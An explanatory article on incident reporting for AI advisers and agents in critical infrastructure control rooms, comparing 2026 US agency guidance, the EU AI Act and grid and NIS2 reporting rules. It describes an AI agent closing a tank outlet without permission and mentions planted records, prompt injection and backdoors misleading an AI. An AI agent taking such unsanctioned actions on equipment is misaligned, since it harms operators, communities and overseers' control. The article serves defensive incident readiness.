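| NUREG-0700 and 0711 | Used in licensing reviews | US nuclear plants | Readable displays and simulator tests with crews | Deliberate deception |

The nuclear sector could close this gap most easily. It already tests crews with failed instruments, so it would mainly need to add scenarios in which the false readings agree with each other and with the AI's advice. Most water works have no comparable testing.

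### What did the October 2026 guidance add?

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for managing incidents with "super intelligence" (SI) agents, its term for generative AI systems that take actions themselves to pursue a goal. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

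Its central concept is the control incident, in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaches the limits set for the agent. Examples include unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, the devices that move equipment such as valves. An agent that closed the tank's outlet without permission would therefore count, but an adviser that wrongly recommended closing it probably would not, because the operator carries out the action.

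The definition also excludes actions that result mainly from prompt injection or a planted backdoor, since these count as instructions from the attacker. This distinction is reasonable in principle because ordinary cybersecurity guidance covers attacks, but it is less helpful during a shift, when the crew may have to respond before anyone knows the cause.

Some of the practices would still transfer well. The agencies advise organisations to define near misses as well as incidents, rehearse their response, and give outsiders a way to report problems. Another utility could use such a channel to tell a water company that the assistant they both use had misdiagnosed a sensor. The agencies also advise against using AI systems to run test attacks where an action outside the task could harm critical systems.

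When NSA (2026) announced the practices on 20 October, its examples were unsanctioned network activity, data theft and system compromise. Control rooms were not the main concern. Plants that already use AI agents may find more guidance in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which covers the risks of such agents in critical infrastructure. NSA (2026) announced that guide with Australian and other partners on 30 April.

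### Would anyone have to report misleading advice?

Suppose an operator follows an AI's advice to recalibrate a level sensor, and the tank overflows and floods the pump room. Whether this counts as an incident depends on the definition of "incident" being used and on why the advice was wrong.

The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote, covers events that jeopardise information or information systems "without lawful authority", as well as violations of law or security policy. Planted maintenance records would qualify even if the contractor had a valid login, but an outdated model would not.

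The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), depends on the harm rather than its cause. It covers incidents in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to results such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "indirectly" matters because an operator may cause the harm by acting on the system's advice. But "irreversible" sets a high bar, since a town's loss of water for a day, for example, is reversible. The reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so in practice it should not apply to AI systems that advise infrastructure operators until December 2027.

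| Event at the tank | US cybersecurity incident | AI control incident | AI Act serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted records mislead the AI and the operator, and the room floods | Yes | Probably not | If the adviser is high-risk and the harm serious |
| An outdated model gives the same advice, and the room floods | No | Probably not | If the adviser is high-risk and the harm serious |
| Planted records mislead the AI, but the operator reads the wall gauge | Yes | Probably not | No |
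| An outdated model gives the same advice, but the operator reads the wall gauge | No | Probably not | No |
| An AI agent closes the outlet without permission, and the room floods | Possibly, as a breach of policy | Yes | If the agent is high-risk and the harm serious |

An event can meet a legal definition of an incident without having to be reported. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 sets a 72-hour deadline only for substantial cyber incidents and leaves the detailed rules to CISA. The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive on network security requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The warning must state whether the company suspects a malicious act, so accidents can also be reportable if they disrupt the service severely enough.

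The North American grid rules treat loss of view and manipulation of view differently. Companies must report when a staffed control centre completely loses monitoring or control for 30 minutes, whatever the cause. They must also report a successful cyberattack on critical systems within an hour of determining that it happened, but operators who believe a false display or a wrong recommendation have no reason to look for an attack.

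The case in which an operator rejects an outdated model's advice meets none of the three definitions in the table, but it is a useful warning because the next operator might accept the same advice. A plant can record such near misses itself, whatever their cause, by saving the readings, the AI's recommendation and the operator's decision each time someone overrules the AI and turns out to be right. If several utilities use the same assistant, its vendor could collect these records and warn the other utilities.
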